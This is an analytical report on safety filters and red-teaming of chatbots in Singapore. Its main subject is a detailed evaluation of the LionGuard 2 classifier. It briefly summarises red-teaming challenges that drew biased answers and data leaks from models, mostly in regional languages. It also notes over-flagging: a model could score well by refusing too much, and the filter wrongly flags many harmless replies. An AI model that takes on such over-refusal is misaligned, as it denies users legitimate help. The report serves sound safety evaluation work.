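In late 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries tried to draw culturally biased answers from four models, in English and in their own languages. They succeeded 1,335 times in the in-person challenge, and 69.4% of those successes were in regional languages, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). IMDA cautions that the participants' language skills influenced this figure. The figure also depends on how many attempts people made in each language, because it is a share of successes rather than a success rate, and it includes results from SEA-LION, which isn't a Western model. A second challenge in 2026 tested for data leaks instead of cultural bias, and GovInsider's *Tricking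 GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) reported a similar lesson, that what works in English doesn't always work in regional languages.

A more controlled test found a smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same prompts in ten languages, including Malay and Mandarin. Human reviewers judged whether the answers were acceptable. Safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, but always within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The models came from two Western companies, France's Mistral and Google, and the translated prompts covered general crimes and privacy, not local slang.

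GovTech has since used RabakBench to test chatbots as well. Its *Responsible AI Bench*, last run in June 2026, gives models 50 adversarial prompts from RabakBench in four settings, such as a physics tutor or a tool for writing job advertisements. Models refused or safely redirected between 76% and 96% of the requests, with an average of 88%. There is no matching set of standard-English prompts, so these rates can't show whether Singlish made the models less safe. A model could also score high by refusing too much. Six of Alibaba's Qwen models ranged from 81% to 95%, so models from a single company covered most of the overall range.

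## How does LionGuard 2 work, and how well?

LionGuard 2 is a small classifier that relies on a much larger American model to represent the text. It beat six commercial and open guardrails on Singaporean tests in Singlish, Chinese and Malay. But it does badly in Tamil, and its lead looks smaller on tests that its developers were less involved in creating.

### From a message to a score

Suppose someone types "don't sabo me leh" to a government chatbot. The application sends the message to text-embedding-3-large, an OpenAI model, which returns an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A neural network with about 850,000 parameters uses the list to calculate a safe-or-unsafe score and scores for the six categories of harm. The application then compares these scores with its threshold.

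The network is only 3.2 MB and runs on an ordinary processor, so nearly all the delay comes from the embedding. Tan and colleagues measured about 250 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for the embedding and 15,000 for the network. They give 300 for the two together, but if one step follows the other, the combined speed can't be higher than the embedding's. At about 250 tokens per second, a 50-token message takes a fifth of a second.

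For categories with two levels of severity, the network gives two probabilities:

p1 = probability that the text is at level 1 or level 2

p2 = probability that the text is at level 2

0 ≤ p2 ≤ p1 ≤ 1

If a text gets p1 = 0.8 and p2 = 0.3 for hatefulness, it has a 20% chance of not being hateful, a 50% chance (0.8 − 0.3) of being discriminatory (level 1), and a 30% chance of being hate speech (level 2). With a threshold of 0.5, the text counts as level 1. If p2 were 0.6, it would count as level 2.

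It is unclear how well LionGuard 2 works at the higher level. Tan and colleagues' results by category include Azure and AWS scores for level 2 hate speech and level 2 self-harm, but no LionGuard 2 scores on the same texts. They use a dash for categories that a guardrail doesn't support or that have no positives, so LionGuard 2 may never have assigned these two labels. The labels cover calls to harm a group and suicide attempts under way, which are among the most urgent things for a filter to catch.

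The safe-or-unsafe score has its own output, so it can conflict with the category scores. For 10% of RabakBench's Singlish texts, and about 4% of texts across five test sets, the overall verdict was "unsafe" but no category score reached the threshold. Tan and colleagues keep the separate output because it improves F1, and they note that the opposite conflict is rare, at under 1%. But an operator who wants to respond differently to different harms would have no category to go by for texts flagged only by the overall score.

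### Training data

Tan and colleagues trained the network on 26,207 texts, about 70% fewer than the first LionGuard used.

| Source | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from Singaporean forums and subreddits | 20,333 | 77.6% |
| WildGuardTrain, an English set of chatbot prompts and replies | 2,558 | 9.8% |
| Local comments rewritten as chatbot queries | 2,098 | 8.0% |
| Reddit posts from a suicide-detection dataset | 924 | 3.5% |
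| Titles of pornographic videos | 294 | 1.1% |

GPT-4o mini did the rewriting. One example in its instructions turns "your advice is garbage" into "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?"

Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the texts. The team chose these language models using the Alt-Test, which found that they matched its human panel most closely. It kept only texts on which all three models agreed, which worked better than a majority vote. But the network therefore learned little from borderline texts, where the models were more likely to disagree. About 13% of the final set, or roughly 3,400 texts, is unsafe, which is very few for a guardrail.

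The team then tested what each part of the data contributed. The network's average F1 score was 80.3 when trained on local comments alone, 45.3 on public English data alone, and 81.5 on both. Tan and colleagues conclude that local data matters most, which is reasonable for Singaporean text, which makes up most of their tests. But the final training set has more than five times as many local comments as English texts, so if the experiment used those same sets, the difference in quantity could explain part of the gap.

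The English data also helped much more in Tamil than it did on average. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, compared with 66.5 for the version trained on the final mix. On SGToxicGuard's Tamil texts, the scores were 30.0 and 71.5.

When the team added GPT-4o mini's Malay and Tamil translations to the Singlish data, the score on RabakBench's Tamil fell from 50.9 to 23.1. After reading some of the translations, Tan and colleagues suspected that the text had lost its toxicity or that the model had missed the context. The same model translated RabakBench, though with approved examples to guide it, which is another reason to be wary of the benchmark's Tamil labels.

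The final training set therefore has no machine-translated text, and Chinese, Malay and Tamil appear only as words mixed into Singlish. LionGuard 2 can still classify a fully Chinese sentence because the embedding model gives it numbers similar to those of a Singlish sentence with the same meaning.

### The American model underneath

This makes the choice of embedding model very important. Tan and colleagues trained the same network on embeddings from six models. It scored 88.1 on RabakBench's Singlish with OpenAI's embeddings and 64.2 with the next best, from the Canadian company Cohere. They suggest that OpenAI's longer embeddings capture finer shades of meaning. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because a newer Cohere model did worse than the older one in all four languages despite having longer embeddings, and scored only 3.8 in Tamil.

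In a pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, the team also fine-tuned LlamaGuard 3, which has 8 billion parameters. It scored 89.8 on the Singlish part of RabakBench, while the small network scored 85.8, and the two scored about the same on the team's own test set. Fine-tuning took 16 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while training the small network took one minute on an ordinary one (probably not counting the time to compute the embeddings). The small network is the better choice for an agency that expects to retrain often as slang changes.

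The pilot is also some of the best evidence that a guardrail's Western origin is not the problem. LlamaGuard 3, an American model, scored 55.2 on the same Singlish texts without local training, and local data raised its score by almost 35 points. Some of that gain must come from learning RabakBench's rules, such as what counts as an insult, rather than from learning Singlish. LionGuard 2 itself depends on an American model for every text it classifies.

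### Results on 17 benchmarks

The 17 benchmarks come from eight datasets because Tan and colleagues count each language separately. One is the team's own test set, where LionGuard 2 scored 77.0 and the next-best guardrail scored 57.1. The table shows F1 scores on the other Singaporean tests, with the best score from any other guardrail in brackets.

| Test | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
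| RabakBench | 88.1 (69.6) | 87.8 (69.7) | 78.4 (74.0) | 66.6 (73.4) |
| SGHateCheck | 98.8 (89.6) | 92.1 (79.1) | 97.4 (89.3) | 64.5 (75.3) |
| SGToxicGuard | 99.7 (94.7) | 98.2 (90.8) | 99.2 (92.0) | 71.5 (87.6) |

LionGuard 2 came first in every language except Tamil. Tan and colleagues put its lead in the other languages at 8 to 25%, but their scores show leads of 4 to 20 points.

The table above corrects the published version, which swaps the Chinese and Malay columns of these results. The comparison of embedding models lists the same LionGuard 2 scores under the opposite headings. RabakBench's own results confirm that those headings are correct, because Google's Model Armor and LlamaGuard 4 both scored higher there in Malay than in Chinese. The swap seems to affect all three tests, because AWS's missing scores, which mark an unsupported language, appear under Malay instead of Chinese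 each time.

The comparison of embedding models has another error. Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding has the same RabakBench scores in Chinese, Malay and Tamil as Cohere's older model, probably because someone copied them from the wrong row. Qwen3-Embedding scores 87.2 on the team's own test set, ten points above OpenAI's model. If that figure is correct, OpenAI's model was not the best on every test.

On general English tests, LionGuard 2 came first on SORRY-Bench (73.7) and SimpleSafetyTests (100). Both contain only unsafe prompts, so a guardrail can't lose points for false alarms. It came second on BeaverTails and second to last on OpenAI's test set, the two English tests that also include harmless texts. One would expect this pattern from a filter that flags too readily.

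The team also tested noisy text by making five copies of each Singlish text in RabakBench with random changes to capitals, punctuation and spelling. LionGuard 2's score fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while OpenAI Moderation's fell from 64.0 to 52.2. But the first LionGuard's score rose from 58.4 to 64.2. Misspellings are unlikely to have made the texts easier to understand, so the noise probably made the first LionGuard flag more of them, which raises the score on a test where most texts are unsafe. The same effect could partly explain why LionGuard 2's score fell so little.

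### Why RabakBench favours LionGuard 2

The same three language models, using the same taxonomy and instructions, produced the labels for both LionGuard 2's training data and RabakBench. If those models share a mistake, such as treating a harmless idiom as self-harm, LionGuard 2 can learn the mistake and RabakBench can score it as correct.

Tan and colleagues also used benchmark scores to make design decisions. They compared embedding models on RabakBench and chose the 85:15 mix of local and English data because it had the highest F1 across their benchmarks. This is common practice, but it means the benchmarks are not a fully independent check on the finished system.

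Even with these advantages, LionGuard 2's scores on RabakBench are less impressive than they look. It averages 80.2 across the four languages, slightly below Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, which Tan and colleagues did not include in their comparison. In Singlish it scores 88.1, barely above the 86.7 a filter would get by flagging everything.

LionGuard 2's lead on SGHateCheck is better evidence because that test predates the shared labels. But SGHateCheck covers only hate speech, and Lee helped create both the test and LionGuard 2.

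### The test by native speakers

Tan and colleagues asked native speakers of Chinese, Malay and Tamil to write 391 test cases and label them by the same taxonomy, so that the test would not rely on translated texts or labels from language models. The writers aimed for difficult cases, such as harmless requests with alarming keywords, disguised spellings and role-playing. Of the 391 cases, 309 were unsafe.

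Azure came first overall, with 72.6% accuracy compared with 70.6% for LionGuard 2. The difference was eight cases, so they were effectively tied. LionGuard 2 led in Chinese (85.5%) and Malay (79.5%), but it was right only 40.7% of the time in Tamil.

Tan and colleagues report accuracy and a weighted F1 score, which averages the F1 scores for unsafe and safe cases in proportion to their numbers. These figures and the number of unsafe and safe cases are enough to calculate how many safe cases each of the two guardrails wrongly flagged and how many unsafe cases it missed.

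| | LionGuard 2: unsafe cases caught | LionGuard 2: safe cases flagged | Azure: unsafe cases caught | Azure: safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 91 of 98 | 10 of 19 | 82 of 98 | 6 of 19 |
| Malay | 113 of 139 | 8 of 27 | 106 of 139 | 16 of 27 |
| Tamil | 23 of 72 | 15 of 36 | 50 or 51 of 72 | 14 or 15 of 36 |

In Tamil, LionGuard 2 flagged a larger share of the safe cases (42%) than of the unsafe ones (32%), so on these cases it was worse than guessing. In Chinese, it caught more unsafe cases than Azure but also raised more false alarms, which might reflect a lower effective threshold. Its clearest success was in Malay, where it caught more unsafe cases and raised half as many false alarms. There were few safe cases, though, and the writers chose them to be confusing, so false alarms should be less common in ordinary use.

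The calculation also shows an error in the published results. They list Azure's weighted F1 in Tamil as 25.7, the same as AWS's, but with Azure's accuracy of 66.7%, the score can't be below 53. Azure's other results imply a score of about 67.

The native speakers' cases give a rough idea of how much RabakBench overstates LionGuard 2's performance. In Chinese, LionGuard 2 leads Azure by 21 points on RabakBench but by only 2.4 on these cases. In Malay, it leads by 12 points on RabakBench and 8.3 on these cases. The tests differ in other ways, including how they calculate F1, so shared labels may not explain the whole difference.

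### An outside test

SEA-SafeguardBench is even more independent, because neither GovTech nor its language models helped produce the labels. It has no Chinese or Singlish, but it includes prompts about local culture that native speakers wrote in Malay and Tamil, and about half of these are harmful. Tasawong and colleagues report the following results for Malaysian prompts in Malay and Singaporean prompts in Tamil.

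| Guardrail | Malay F1 | Malay false alarms | Malay AUPRC | Tamil F1 | Tamil false alarms | Tamil AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 80.2 | 11.2% | 89.1 | 44.4 | 23.3% | 56.7 |
| LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 66.0 | 0.0% | 96.9 | 71.6 | 0.0% | 94.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35.9 | 0.0% | 92.6 | 3.7 | 0.0% | 80.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 23.8 | 0.0% | 79.9 | 37.8 | 0.0% | 90.0 |

At default settings, LionGuard 2 had by far the best F1 score of these four in Malay. But LlamaGuard 3 and OpenAI Moderation both had a higher AUPRC, which measures performance across all thresholds. They separate harmful from harmless Malay prompts better than LionGuard 2, but miss many harmful ones at their default settings. An agency might therefore get much of LionGuard 2's benefit in Malay by lowering the threshold of a filter it already has. In Tamil, LionGuard 2's AUPRC is only slightly better than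 the score of about 50 that random guessing would get.

LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 88.6 on English prompts about Singaporean culture, the highest of the dedicated guardrails compared, and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless prompts. This is good evidence that the system works outside its developers' own tests, although the prompts are not in Singlish.

LionGuard 2 performs much worse on chatbot replies. On general topics in English, it wrongly flagged 40.7% of harmless replies, compared with 7.4% for LlamaGuard 3. Some of these replies respond to harmful requests, so they may discuss a dangerous subject without helping anyone do harm. LionGuard 2 was trained mostly on forum comments, so its training data probably included few such replies. An agency that wants to use it to check a chatbot's output should first test how often it flags harmless replies.

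In their later SEA-Guard paper, Tasawong and colleagues write that LionGuard 2 did poorly on cultural tests because it wasn't designed for Southeast Asian languages and cultures. Weak scores in Thai or Burmese don't count against a filter built for Singapore, but weak scores in Tamil do, because it is one of the country's official languages.

### Deployment and later versions

LionGuard 2 has replaced the first LionGuard on AI Guardian, GovTech's platform for public agencies. Thian reports that agencies can use it as an online service for their language-model systems. Developers can switch it on within an ordinary request to a language model. The team has published the network's weights for research and public-interest use, along with the rewritten queries from the training data. It has not released the rest of the data because of privacy and copyright.

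Tan and colleagues name three main limitations: LionGuard 2 depends on a closed embedding model, its overall and category scores sometimes conflict, and it performs weakly in Tamil. If OpenAI changes its embedding model, they may have to retrain and retest the classifier. For Tamil, they plan to look for better translations and other ways of splitting text into tokens. They also recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

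The two later versions use different embedding models. According to GovTech's demonstration page, version 2.1 uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, and the "lite" version uses embeddinggemma-300m, a small Google model that anyone can download. An agency could therefore run the lite version entirely on its own machines, without an outside service. Both versions still rely on an American company's model. The scores above are for version 2 and may not hold for the later versions.

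No known public data show how LionGuard 2 performs in real use, such as how many messages it screens and flags or how often officers overrule it. Tan and colleagues write that its deployment validates the approach, but deployment shows only that agencies can run it, not that its decisions are right. They say they monitor usage on AI Guardian, so GovTech may already have some of the data needed to check its decisions. A few hundred randomly chosen messages from everyday use, labelled by people who had not seen LionGuard 2's results, would give a first estimate of its false-alarm rate.
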